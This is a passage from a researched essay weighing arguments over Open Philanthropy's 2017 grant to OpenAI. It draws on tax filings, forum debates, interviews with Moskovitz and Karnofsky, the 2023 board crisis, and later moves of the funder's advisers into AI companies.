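Few people would dispute the 0%. OpenAI was already fifteen months old when Open Philanthropy recommended the grant, so the grant could not have affected whether OpenAI was founded. As one user pointed out, critics usually make the more modest claim that without the $30 million, OpenAI would have had less to spend, or would have accepted worse terms from somebody else, and would have moved more slowly for a while.

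Moskovitz's answer to that claim is less straightforward. If the grant postponed the for-profit entity, it did have an effect, and the dispute is about whether it slowed AI development or sped it up. OpenAI told the IRS that it created the new company "to help rapidly scale investments in compute and talent". Postponing such a company could well have slowed AI development, which is the best argument for Moskovitz's hope. But OpenAI's researchers also spent the extra months running experiments, and a laboratory with better results can ask investors for more money. Moskovitz did not explain how he weighed the delay against the chance that the company would be stronger when it started.

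### Whether more money meant more experiments

One forum user challenged him on this point. The user thought OpenAI had to reach some critical level of success before its money ran out, or a company like Microsoft would never have invested $1 billion. If an expensive experiment in 2017 had disappointed, the user argued, the researchers would have had to choose between adjusting it for another try and giving up on the approach, and the choice might have depended on how much money they had left. A for-profit company without impressive results would also have had to compete with many other AI start-ups for investors.

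The user compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a spectacular AI model. The figures were only illustrative, but they show that the disagreement depends on how much other money OpenAI had. With $70 million from other sources, its chance of at least one win would be 1 − 0.99^70, or about 51%, and another $30 million would raise it to 63%. With $970 million from other sources, its chance would already exceed 99.99%, and the extra $30 million would add less than two thousandths of a percentage point. The user accepted that the grant could have made only a small difference if OpenAI had access to much more money.

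Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad. He asked why success had to be all or nothing, when OpenAI could have raised a smaller sum at a lower valuation. To replace the grant, it needed to raise $30 million, not $1 billion, by the time its existing money ran out, and a much less impressive model might have been enough for that. He had seen many funding rounds as a board member of Vicarious, the third company Open Philanthropy considered in 2017. He wrote that Vicarious had needed "someone getting excited about the story" and some smaller milestones along the way.

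His experience is relevant because few of his critics had sat on the board of an AI laboratory while it raised money. But Vicarious was a company with shares to sell, while OpenAI was a non-profit and had no valuation until it created a for-profit entity. It could have done so in 2018, but it would have had to persuade investors to accept an unusual structure while asking them for money.

He also pointed out that OpenAI's original funders, including Elon Musk, had promised up to $1 billion, which it should in theory have been able to draw on. OpenAI's tax filings give some reason to doubt this. According to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page that collects those filings, OpenAI received contributions of $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017 and $49.9 million in 2018. The total of $96.9 million, which includes what Open Philanthropy had paid by then, is less than a tenth of $1 billion.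 Perhaps OpenAI didn't ask its founding backers for more. But Musk's promised money was least certain when OpenAI would have needed it most, because he left the board in February 2018, just as spending was growing quickly.

The filings also give some support to the user's picture of research as a gamble. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* reproduces OpenAI's tax return for 2018, in which OpenAI listed its main technical accomplishments of the year as a robot hand that could handle objects with great dexterity and a team of programs that beat strong human players at the video game Dota 2. OpenAI did not mention language models there, though that work led to ChatGPT. If OpenAI did not yet know which of its projects mattered most, it is hard to say which it would have cut with $10 million a year less.

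### Who proposed the grant

Another user objected that giving up a board seat seemed like a big concession, and wondered why OpenAI would have agreed to it if it could have raised the same money on easier terms. Moskovitz replied that a young venture gives up little by granting a major backer a seat unless the relationship is hostile, and recalled Altman's friendly invitation.

That recollection seems at odds with the 2017 grant page, where Open Philanthropy wrote that it had proposed the grant itself. The accounts may describe different moments. Altman could have told Open Philanthropy early on that it was welcome to join in, and the specific terms could have come later. Where the accounts conflict, the 2017 page is the better evidence. Open Philanthropy published it at the time, after OpenAI's staff had reviewed it, whereas Moskovitz was recalling another man's attitude years later with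 the help of some old messages.

The conflict matters because it changes which options Open Philanthropy had. In Moskovitz's version, OpenAI was raising money anyway, and Open Philanthropy could take part or stay out. According to the 2017 page, OpenAI had asked only for safety money, so a grant for safety research was also an option. But Moskovitz considered only what would have happened with no grant.

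### How many months the money bought

The number of months that $30 million would have funded OpenAI is roughly 30 divided by the year's spending in millions of dollars, multiplied by 12. The spending figures below come from the filings that ProPublica collected.

| Year | OpenAI's reported spending | Months that $30 million would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $28.7 million | 12.6 |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | 7.0 |
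| 2019 | $3.3 million | 108 |

The 2019 figure can't be used here because OpenAI moved most of its work into the new company that year, and the filing covers only the remaining non-profit. At the 2017 and 2018 rates of spending, the grant would have covered between seven months and a little over a year, far less than the three years implied by one critic's guess that OpenAI spent $9 million a year.

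Without the grant, OpenAI would also have needed investors at most roughly seven to thirteen months sooner, assuming it kept spending at the same rate and nobody else replaced the money. It created the for-profit entity in March 2019, so it would instead have done so between February and August 2018. It would then have gone to investors with its robot hand and its video game players, but without GPT-2, the language model it announced in February 2019. Moskovitz and his critics disagree about whether investors would have paid as much at that point.

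Open Philanthropy had agreed to pay OpenAI $10 million a year, but the calculation treats the grant as a lump sum that OpenAI saved until its other money ran out. Each payment would have covered about four months of spending in 2017, or a little over two months in 2018. OpenAI's spending more than doubled from 2016 to 2017 and nearly doubled again the year after. A laboratory that grows this fast may respond to a smaller income by hiring fewer people and buying less computing, so that its money lasts just as long but its research slows down. Salaries and benefits made up only $15.4 million of OpenAI's 2018 spending. The other $36.1 million included computing, and OpenAI could probably have cut some of it quickly.

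The filings also don't show when Open Philanthropy's money arrived. OpenAI reported in *SCHEDULE O*, a supplement to its 2018 tax return, that a donor had pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. Open Philanthropy would still have owed that amount after a first payment of $10 million, but OpenAI did not name the donor, and other backers had also made pledges. If OpenAI had received two or all three of Open Philanthropy's payments by the end of 2018, they made up between a fifth and a third of all the contributions it had received since the start of 2016. The grant was a much larger share of the money OpenAI received than of the $1 billion it had been pledged.

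OpenAI's cash position is the best evidence of whether the money mattered at the time. OpenAI began 2018 with $6.5 million in cash, according to Siviq, enough for about six weeks at that year's rate of spending. If Open Philanthropy paid its first $10 million in 2017, as the schedule implies, OpenAI would have ended that year about $3.5 million short without it, unless it had cut its costs or found the money elsewhere. OpenAI also owed $3.0 million to its own officers, directors or senior employees at the end of 2017, a debt it no longer had a year later. Critics can take the loan as a sign that cash was tight, but it also shows that people close to OpenAI would put in money when it needed some, and Moskovitz's argument depends on that.

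### If another funder would have paid

If Moskovitz is right that someone else would have supplied the $30 million, the charge that the money sped up AI fails, but so does part of the original case for the grant. Open Philanthropy had expected general support for OpenAI to do some good even apart from the partnership, but money that another funder would have provided anyway does neither good nor harm. The grant would have bought Open Philanthropy a board seat and a closer relationship with the laboratory, and its value would depend entirely on what Karnofsky achieved there.

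The argument also deals only with money. In another forum discussion, in 2023, a defender of the grant called it quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made, because the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence. The defender's main concern was that the grant had implicitly endorsed OpenAI and encouraged people from the effective altruism movement to work there. The defender guessed that these people had brought powerful AI forward by between six months and three years, and the effect of the money seemed tiny by comparison. The defender also thought that most of them would have worked at OpenAI without the grant, and that their presence was probably good on balance. But if even a few joined because a cautious funder had approved of the laboratory, $30 million from another source would not have had the same effect.

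The defender also argued that the grant would have been an amazingly good trade if it had made the race to build advanced AI 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but added that the speed-up was probably much more than 0.001%. A critic replied that even a 0.1% speed-up might do more harm than the extra focus did good, though the critic was very unsure. Neither had evidence for the 5% figure. Over a 20-year path to transformative AI, the period Open Philanthropy had in mind in 2017, 0.001% is less than two hours and 0.1% is about a week.

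Another problem with arguing that somebody else would have paid is that every funder can say it. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, listed early support for three leading laboratories from people worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, an investor and donor to AI safety, and Musk had invested in DeepMind, Open Philanthropy had supported OpenAI, and a group that included Tallinn and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Each funder might truthfully argue that its own money made little difference, but together they may have made a large difference by giving all three laboratories money and a reputation for caution early on.

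An investor in Anthropic who also gives to AI safety accepted part of this criticism. In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, the investor made much the same defence as Moskovitz, arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds and that venture capitalists would usually have funded Anthropic from the start. But the investor called the criticism fair under functional decision theory, which roughly tells people to choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. The investor noted that Moskovitz had followed a similar policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. A grant earns no proceeds, so the comparison with the OpenAI grant is imperfect. Still, Moskovitz did not consider in his forum comments what happens when many cautious funders reason as he does.

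Moskovitz does best on the third of the five tests of an account, because he named specific alternatives to the grant, and outsiders can check some of what he said against tax filings and the dates of OpenAI's fundraising. He offered little on the original prediction, since he mentioned messages from 2016 but quoted none of them. The only result of the grant he cited was that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to think about safety. He rejected the charge of acceleration but did not say whether the grant was good overall, and he did not name any change in how he or Open Philanthropy would decide such a case in future.

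### Karnofsky's answer on the podcast

In *Holden Karnofsky* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky how he thought about the risk that some of his giving would do harm, and gave the OpenAI grant as an example. Patel published the interview on 3 January 2023, but they probably spoke some months earlier. Karnofsky named Sam Bankman-Fried among the billionaires interested in doing as much good as possible, which he is unlikely to have done after Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. If so, he gave his verdict on the grant before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month and set off the commercial rush that critics now blame on the grant.

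Karnofsky began with a general standard, telling Patel that Open Philanthropy wants grants with more upside than downside and leans towards caution about harm. Before a large decision, staff often try very hard to understand what could go wrong. They generally go ahead if they still think the benefits are greater once further research is no longer worth the effort. He did not think a philanthropist could avoid harm at all costs, because everything anyone does has unintended effects. But he considered it irresponsible to enter a field with a theory that a little more homework would have shown to be wrong.

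By this standard, a grant can turn out badly without having been a bad decision, which is reasonable. But to apply it, readers have to judge the analysis behind the grant, and Open Philanthropy never published the part of its OpenAI analysis that dealt with possible harm.

Karnofsky then said he understood the complaint that OpenAI had advanced AI and added to the hype around it, leaving less time to prepare. He agreed that, other things being equal, faster progress is bad. This went further than his answer in June 2017, when he had called it misleading to think of safety and capabilities research as rivals in a race. But he did not think speed was the only consideration. He said OpenAI had done good things and set some important precedents, and he guessed that it cared more about the risks than whatever company would have done similar work in its place. He did not accept that it was a negative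 force, though he called the question "highly debatable".

He said the grant itself was "a completely different thing" because it was largely meant to give Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions. He recalled that it gave Open Philanthropy a board seat "for a few years" at a crucial time for the lab's governance. His wording lends some support to the claim that the agreement over the seat had a fixed term. He said there had been benefits but did not name any.

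Karnofsky was right to separate OpenAI's record from the grant's, but the distinction weakens part of his own defence. He compared OpenAI with the company that might have existed instead, whereas Moskovitz was sure that OpenAI would have existed without Open Philanthropy. If Moskovitz is right, Open Philanthropy can take credit only for whatever Karnofsky changed once he was at OpenAI, not for OpenAI being better than that other company. Karnofsky's answer about what he changed was as general as Moskovitz's.

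His overall verdict is unclear because the published transcript is garbled at the key sentence. It has him saying that he does not look back on the grant as "one of the better grants we've made", followed directly by "not one of the worse ones". He may have meant that it was one of the better grants, in which case the transcriber added "don't" by mistake, or that it was neither one of the better grants nor one of the worse. The rest of his answer fits the first reading better, since he had just defended both OpenAI and the seat. Right afterwards he admitted that Open Philanthropy had done many things that did not work out, but he did not count this grant among them.

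Even with that doubt, Karnofsky comes closer than Moskovitz to passing the test of judgement, because he at least tried to rank the grant against others. When he discussed the counterfactual, he spoke about OpenAI as a whole, not the $30 million. He recalled the grant's purpose, but not how likely Open Philanthropy had thought it was to succeed. He named no change that followed from the experience, since the careful research he described was existing practice. His personal interest is also relevant, because his wife was president of Anthropic by then and he has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

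Later in 2023, Karnofsky gave another long interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. In its summary, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy, listed four parts of his plan for a safe transition to advanced AI: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and creating a successful and careful AI laboratory. He evidently still believed one of the ideas behind the 2017 grant, that the world is safer if a careful organisation is among the leaders. The plan does not show whether he still thought OpenAI was the right laboratory to back.

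### The claim of confidential benefits

One forum user asked whether the board seat had led to any clear successes that Open Philanthropy could share. Another thought it had, but that nobody could make the successes public. This user remembered hearing from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, that the grant had led to positive changes. According to this user, Cotra did not think the grant was a bad decision in retrospect, but a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing the changes.

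This is a stranger's memory of a remark, with no date and none of Cotra's own words. It fits with Moskovitz's caution about what he could legally share, so it may well be accurate. But readers can't check it, or tell from it whether the changes were large, whether Karnofsky caused them or whether they lasted after he left. It passes only one of the five tests, the test of judgement, and only at second hand. If Cotra did say this, the agreement did not stop her from giving a verdict in conversation, so it probably would not have stopped Open Philanthropy from publishing one.

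Some forum users looked for the grant's benefits in OpenAI's public actions. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment, over four years. One user thought this alone showed that the grant had been worthwhile. Another replied that the share would shrink quickly as OpenAI bought more computing power, and estimated that the amount used to train leading models grew about 4.2 times a year. If OpenAI's total supply grew at that rate, 20% of its 2023 supply would be less than 0.1% of its supply in 2027. Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board nearly two years before the announcement. His early advocacy may have helped to make such a pledge possible, but so may many other things, including the work of OpenAI's own alignment researchers.

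### Moskovitz in 2025

Moskovitz returned to the subject in October 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*. He described himself and his colleagues as early donors to OpenAI and mentioned that he was an observer on Anthropic's board. He said there was always a tension over whether work that creates capabilities also creates dangerous ones, and he thought the risk applied even to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, which most people count as safety research. He called the tension "super real" and said he did not feel "super resolved" about it.

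Moskovitz sounded less certain in the interview than he had on the forum, though he was talking about a general problem and did not withdraw his argument about the 2017 grant. Another of his remarks in the interview bears more directly on that argument. When the interviewer suggested that the old worries about releasing GPT-2 now seemed quaint, Moskovitz disagreed. He said researchers would call the release dangerous because it "accelerated the race", not because they had feared the model would take over the world. He compared the release to a starting gun.

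OpenAI announced GPT-2 about two years into Open Philanthropy's three-year grant, when it was still a non-profit funded by donations. If the model did start the race, critics can ask whether OpenAI would have built it as soon with $10 million a year less, or with investors to satisfy from 2018. That question is more precise than whether OpenAI would have existed. On Moskovitz's theory, OpenAI would have created its for-profit entity before GPT-2 and perhaps built the model sooner, while his critics would expect a poorer laboratory to have run fewer experiments and built it later. OpenAI's budgets and research plans from 2017 and 2018 might help settle the matter, and Karnofsky was on the board in both years.

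Moskovitz also told Stratechery that in the early years he had dismissed the dangers of AI as science fiction. Around the time of GPT-2, he still thought that language models could not do mathematics and would never scale. He later went back to such statements, found that he had been "totally wrong", and revised his view of the risks. If he held similar views in 2017, he would have had little reason to worry that $30 million might bring dangerous AI closer, though Open Philanthropy's staff were already planning for transformative AI within 20 years.

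## Late 2023 and 2024: renewed criticism after OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Many employees and investors took his side, and he returned five days later. Three of the four directors who had removed him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, left the board as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy had justified its 2017 grant mainly by the influence it hoped to gain over safety and governance at OpenAI, and critics could now cite a public example of the directors' limited power over Altman.

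### The board's power and its limits

The board had shrunk from nine members to six during 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left between January and July, and Loeber found no sign that anyone replaced them. The remaining members were Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who worked for OpenAI, and Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who did not.

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI over the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Altman reportedly complained that it faulted OpenAI's safety efforts and praised those of its rival Anthropic. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted on the day Altman returned, thought Altman had wanted to use the paper as a pretext to expel Toner. In Gwern's view, Altman could then have appointed new directors who agreed with him and kept a permanent majority.

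This is an outsider's reconstruction, but the vote counts show how much one seat could matter. If Sutskever had stayed with the other two insiders, removing Toner would have turned a 3–3 split into a 3–2 majority for Altman. Sutskever instead sided with the three outside directors, giving them four of the six votes. If an ally of Altman had held Toner's seat, there would have been only three votes to dismiss him, and the motion would have failed.

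The four directors had the votes to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. Since 2019, most of OpenAI's work had taken place in its for-profit company, which relied on Microsoft's money and on staff who could leave. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI created that company, so the change that most weakened later directors may have happened during his term. His position on it is unknown, and it matters more than it seemed to in 2019.

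Toner has also described a board that knew too little to supervise. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported her account that the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026, she said she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to the Daily Journal. Courthouse News reported her view that OpenAI gave safety less priority after it added a for-profit entity. It also reported McCauley's testimony that small interactions had made her doubt whether she could trust Altman.

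Both women had lost a public fight with Altman, and the new board disputed their claims. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined after the crisis, wrote that the law firm WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They said the review rejected the idea that any AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. The new board had commissioned that review, so it was hardly neutral either. But Toner has also said the dismissal was about trust and accountability. The crisis is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was doing something dangerous in November 2023, and much better evidence that its directors had little control over the company.

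### Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy

Toner was previously a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, according to her OECD biography. While there, she recommended grants, including $1.5 million in 2017 for AI governance work at UCLA's law school. In 2019 she became director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which started with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI (2021) cited her expertise in AI policy when it announced her appointment to its board.

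These links are well documented, but the claim that Karnofsky picked Toner as his successor is still speculation. Loeber inferred it from the timing and from their shared past at Open Philanthropy. A later biographical account states it as fact, citing an Australian newspaper profile from the week of the crisis, but quotes neither Karnofsky nor Toner. People stated the claim more confidently as they repeated it. One participant in a 2024 discussion of the grant wrote that Karnofsky had endorsed Toner, but supported this with a passage that said only that he might have.

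If he did recommend her, the other directors could still have refused, particularly if the agreement over the seat had expired. She also no longer worked for Open Philanthropy. A reader of Loeber's timeline concluded that Open Philanthropy was a bystander to the affair, and no public evidence shows that its staff knew of the plan to dismiss Altman.

Loeber was more suspicious. He pointed out that Toner and McCauley both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that he said Open Philanthropy had mostly funded. Another member of that advisory board worked for Open Philanthropy. Loeber thought it inappropriate for two of OpenAI's six directors to have such close ties to the same organisation, because they would tend to vote alike. On this view, Open Philanthropy's network had more influence in 2023 than its single seat in 2017 would suggest.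 But two people may vote alike because they agree, and Sutskever, who had no such tie that Loeber could find, cast the deciding vote. Sutskever also compiled a document for the outside directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

### Fowler's case against the decision-makers

The best-known criticism of the grant after the crisis was a 2024 post in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. Fowler argued that OpenAI was putting capabilities ahead of safety and that Open Philanthropy should have expected this, because people rarely turn down huge profits and power. He added that decision-makers have nothing at stake if they suffer no consequences for terrible decisions. He concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should be "anywhere near AI Safety decision making", and he named Karnofsky and Paul Christiano,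 one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers in 2017. He also wanted "objective third parties" to re-examine potentially every major decision these people had been involved in.

Fowler acknowledged that he knew nothing about Open Philanthropy's internal workings. When others asked why he thought the grant was bad, he cited its weak effect on governance, since the board had failed to remove Altman for good. He thought the grant had let OpenAI "safety-wash" its product, or look more responsible than it was, though he was unsure how much this mattered. From what he had seen at conferences and on job boards, he also thought the relationship had led people to work at OpenAI. He argued that the money would have done serious harm if it had sped up AI, and estimated that $30 million could instead have funded an organisation like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for four to ten years.

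The point about governance has the best evidence because the outcome of the crisis was public. Fowler's impression that people went to OpenAI because of the grant is plausible, but he did not say how many did and could not say what they would have done otherwise. Another participant thought the focus on $30 million was misplaced, because the people who had spent years doing capabilities work at OpenAI had surely contributed far more. This participant saw their work as only loosely connected to the grant, through a general approval of trying to influence laboratories from the inside.

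Few of the replies supported excluding everyone involved. Joe Collman, who was not sure the grant had been a bad idea, worried that such a penalty would discourage funders from taking risks, since they can be blamed for a risky grant but hardly anyone notices the good grants they never make. He thought Open Philanthropy had recently been too cautious. He conceded that funding a process with clear, foreseeable harms is worse than wasting money on something hard to justify, and said people might reasonably punish the first kind of grant as long as they didn't punish the second.

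Ebenezer Dukakis objected to Fowler's tone. He recommended investigating failures as some software engineers do, without looking for someone to blame, so that the people involved will say what happened. Someone replied that this works inside a company, where a manager can order an investigation, and asked who Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable to. In 2017 Karnofsky shared final approval of grants with Cari Tuna, so she and Dustin Moskovitz were best placed to ask for a review. Neither has published one.

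When a commenter asked who Fowler's objective outsiders could be, he conceded that it would be better to look for people who had predicted the problem at the time. His demand that outsiders review whole careers also went further than anything Open Philanthropy had planned. In 2017 it had intended to review one grant.

### Whether a bad company means a bad grant

A commenter called Buck replied that even if OpenAI was bad, the grant was not necessarily bad. He quoted Open Philanthropy's 2017 statement that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. Open Philanthropy had not argued that it would be good to speed up OpenAI. Fowler agreed and said he had not meant to suggest that acceleration was the grant's purpose.

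Buck was right that if OpenAI would have behaved just as badly or worse without the grant, its later conduct is no reason to condemn the people who made the grant. But his argument makes the partnership the main thing to examine, and the public evidence is thinnest there. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also expected general support for OpenAI to be beneficial in itself. This implies that Open Philanthropy thought a better-funded OpenAI was probably good for the world, so OpenAI's conduct does have some bearing on the grant.

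One defender of the grant argued that the board crisis was not the clear failure Fowler took it for. While Altman was out, prediction market traders thought he might well stay out. If he had, Fowler would presumably have called the influence on governance impressive. Fowler moved slightly towards this view but replied that Open Philanthropy had known OpenAI far better than the average trader did.

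The markets do show that the outcome was uncertain, and coming close to winning reflects better on the board than its final defeat suggests. But to credit the grant for this, the defenders have to assume that Toner owed her seat to it, which relies on the same speculation about Karnofsky's choice that Loeber used to criticise the board.

### What people could have known in 2017

Another defence came from a participant who accepted most of what Fowler said about OpenAI and thought the grant had probably done more harm than good, but still considered it a great decision given what people knew in 2017. If the grant had a small chance of an enormous benefit, it could be worth making even though it would probably fail, so its failure does not show that the decision was careless.

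This is the right way to judge the decision-makers' competence, and it fits hits-based giving. The remaining question is whether a careful person in 2017 would have given more weight to the possible harm.

Some people did warn early. Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that if anything could be done at that stage about the risks of superintelligent AI, OpenAI was making things worse. In June 2017, Karnofsky cast doubt on whether anything could be done at that stage when he played down what early safety research could achieve on its own. A LessWrong participant, who wanted many of those involved to be dismissed, said he had argued publicly since 2018 that incentives and conflicts of interest would cause attempts to influence laboratories from the inside to fail. That was a year after the grant but well before its term ended.

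These warnings show that the objection was available at the time, but they don't show that it was obviously correct. OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017 and its founders had not yet sought outside investors, so Fowler's claim that the outcome was the default is easier to make in hindsight. Open Philanthropy had also talked to people who shared the worry. Another commenter proposed judging leaders by how they treat opponents, with more patience for those who admit that a decision is a close call than for those who tell critics to go away. Karnofsky does fairly well by that measure. He called the grant risky in 2017, admitted that consulting critics did not make him right, and later said it was highly debatable whether OpenAI was a negative force.

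But to judge whether the grant was a good bet, readers need the odds that staff gave at the time, including the odds of speeding up AI, and Open Philanthropy has not published them. Without those estimates, neither Fowler nor his opponents can show whether the decision was good or plainly bad. In an earlier forum debate, one researcher who supported the grant agreed that the public write-up did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy and that people were right to demand better. The participant who thought the grant a great bet with a bad result judged both the decision and its outcome, which Open Philanthropy has not done.

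### Whether losing the seat was the larger mistake

One commenter thought $30 million for a seat on the board of a future leader in AI was still not obviously a bad purchase. The commenter thought the mistake was losing the seat. About half the board seemed to care particularly about AI safety at the start of 2023, and none of those directors were left a year later. The commenter was surprised that people had put so little effort into keeping such an important asset, but conceded that a single seat might never have been enough.

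The vote to remove Altman supports part of this, since it could not have passed without the director who perhaps took over Karnofsky's seat. Open Philanthropy could also have planned better for the family conflict of interest that ended his time on the board. But if its right to a seat lasted only three years, that right had expired by late 2021. The directors also lost in 2023 despite having enough votes to remove Altman, and another ally on the board would not have stopped the staff from leaving or Microsoft from hiring them.

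It would have been more useful to secure strong powers for the board, such as a right to approve major releases or to see safety tests before them, while OpenAI still needed donations. It is unknown whether Karnofsky sought such powers. One participant said that judging the grant requires knowing what he did on the board and what OpenAI would have done without him.

On 18 November 2023, after Altman's dismissal, an Effective Altruism Forum user wrote that the grant still looked like a good bet. The user feared that Altman and Brockman would either start a less cautious laboratory or return to OpenAI and remove the directors most concerned with safety. Within days, Altman returned to OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

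### Who replied

Nobody in the LessWrong discussion spoke for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky or Moskovitz. Wei Dai, a prominent contributor to the site, was frustrated that those directly involved were ignoring the matter, though he thought Fowler's call to exclude them might go too far. Moskovitz had already answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum about the board seat, where he argued that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere.

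Confidentiality may explain some of this. One participant thought most people who disagreed with Fowler were bound by formal duties or reluctant to say anything that might reflect badly on Anthropic. Others suspected that Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, might have signed an agreement not to criticise it. According to Wei Dai, someone asked Karnofsky in 2022 about OpenAI's use of such agreements, and he replied that he did not know whether OpenAI used them and had not signed one himself. Wei Dai thought Karnofsky should have asked his contacts there. If Karnofsky's answer was complete, he had made no promise to avoid criticising OpenAI, though he may still have had to keep the board's business private.

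Christiano's career has since gone in the opposite direction from the one Fowler wanted, and he has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that grew out of the original laboratory. Critics can see this as proof that nobody faced consequences for the grant. The grant's defenders can say that one of the advisers behind Open Philanthropy's early strategy now has a formal role in OpenAI's governance, though he may owe the appointment entirely to his years leading alignment research at OpenAI.

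### Muehlhauser's clarifications

Open Philanthropy's staff did respond to other complaints about their AI work. In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance and policy grants, posted a list of clarifications on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wanted to correct what he described as a growing number of misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy funded and why.

He wrote that a rejection doesn't reveal the reason for it, and that a grant doesn't mean Open Philanthropy endorses everything the recipient does. His colleagues also advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures, and over the past year had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from those donors to work on catastrophic risks. He noted that some applicants might prefer a funder without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies. He thus acknowledged that these connections could be a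 drawback, though he didn't discuss the OpenAI grant.

Muehlhauser thought the leading AI companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity" and that their precautions were inadequate. He wanted people to criticise specific reckless behaviour and to protect employees who expose it. He wrote that several grantees already criticised the companies regularly, but he thought such criticism was too rare. Some grantees also campaigned for rules that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose.

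Some readers doubted that such criticism was common, so Muehlhauser later added a list of examples from staff and grantees that a colleague had collected. He called it a convenience sample, so it cannot show what share of grantees speak out. A reader then asked whether two of the people listed, a journalist at Vox's Future Perfect and a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, had any real tie to Open Philanthropy. After his colleague checked again, Muehlhauser admitted that the list should not have included Future Perfect's journalists, but said that Open Philanthropy had previously funded the Alignment Research Center. He was similarly open when readers asked about conservative policy groups, and confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some of their work.

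The list is good evidence against the charge that Open Philanthropy's money keeps people quiet about AI companies. A funder that wanted to please OpenAI or Anthropic would be unlikely to collect its grantees' attacks on them. One reader speculated that Good Ventures might be less willing to fund people who publicly criticised Good Ventures itself or Moskovitz. Muehlhauser replied to only a few of that reader's points and did not address this one.

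The charge of acceleration is separate because it concerns what the grants caused. If a funder pays for a laboratory's computers in 2017 and for a critic of that laboratory in 2024, the critic may persuade a government to pass a useful law, but that would not undo the research already done on those computers. To answer the charge, Open Philanthropy would have to estimate how much its money and endorsement had sped up the development of powerful AI, and say whether it would now turn down a similar grant. Muehlhauser could not settle either question by adding more examples.

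His description of the wider programme is more directly relevant. He wrote that most of the funding went to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, for example through Epoch AI, because so much about the risks was uncertain. Companies that build AI can also hire that talent and use that knowledge.

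## 2021 to 2026: advisers, staff and grantees who founded or joined AI companies

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote those clarifications, had sat on Anthropic's board while he worked for Open Philanthropy. He was one of several Open Philanthropy advisers, staff and grantees who founded, joined or helped govern AI companies.

Open Philanthropy's responsibility for these people's moves into AI companies depends on its involvement with each of them. It took advice from Dario Amodei, who already worked at OpenAI. It employed Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith for years and gave them time to develop their ideas about AI. It funded training and research for many others, whom companies could then hire. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, went further and bought shares in Anthropic.

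### Amodei and the founding of Anthropic

Amodei was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers in 2017. According to Mathews and Goldman, he left OpenAI in late 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too focused on commercial products and neglecting safety research. He became chief executive and she became president. Investors valued the company at $60 billion in January 2025 and at $965 billion by mid-2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (2026).

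Open Philanthropy deserves little credit or blame for Amodei's career. He was already a researcher at a leading AI lab when he advised it, and he needed little encouragement from it to start a company. He probably influenced Open Philanthropy more than it influenced him, since its technical advisers had helped it choose OpenAI as a grantee.

Amodei's case bears on acceleration mainly because of the OpenAI grant. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic's researchers had played "a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities", and gave Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example. Amodei did that work at OpenAI, which announced GPT-2 while Open Philanthropy's grant was still running. Moskovitz later compared the release of GPT-2 to a starting gun. If Moskovitz and Carlsmith are both right, Open Philanthropy helped fund the laboratory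 where one of its advisers did some of the work that sped up AI.

It is harder to say whether the founding of Anthropic sped up AI further. Losing experienced researchers may have slowed OpenAI for a while, but OpenAI also gained a competitor. By early 2025, Mathews and Goldman described Anthropic as under pressure to improve its models as fast as possible, because OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that reason step by step and Anthropic had not.

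### Karnofsky's two moves

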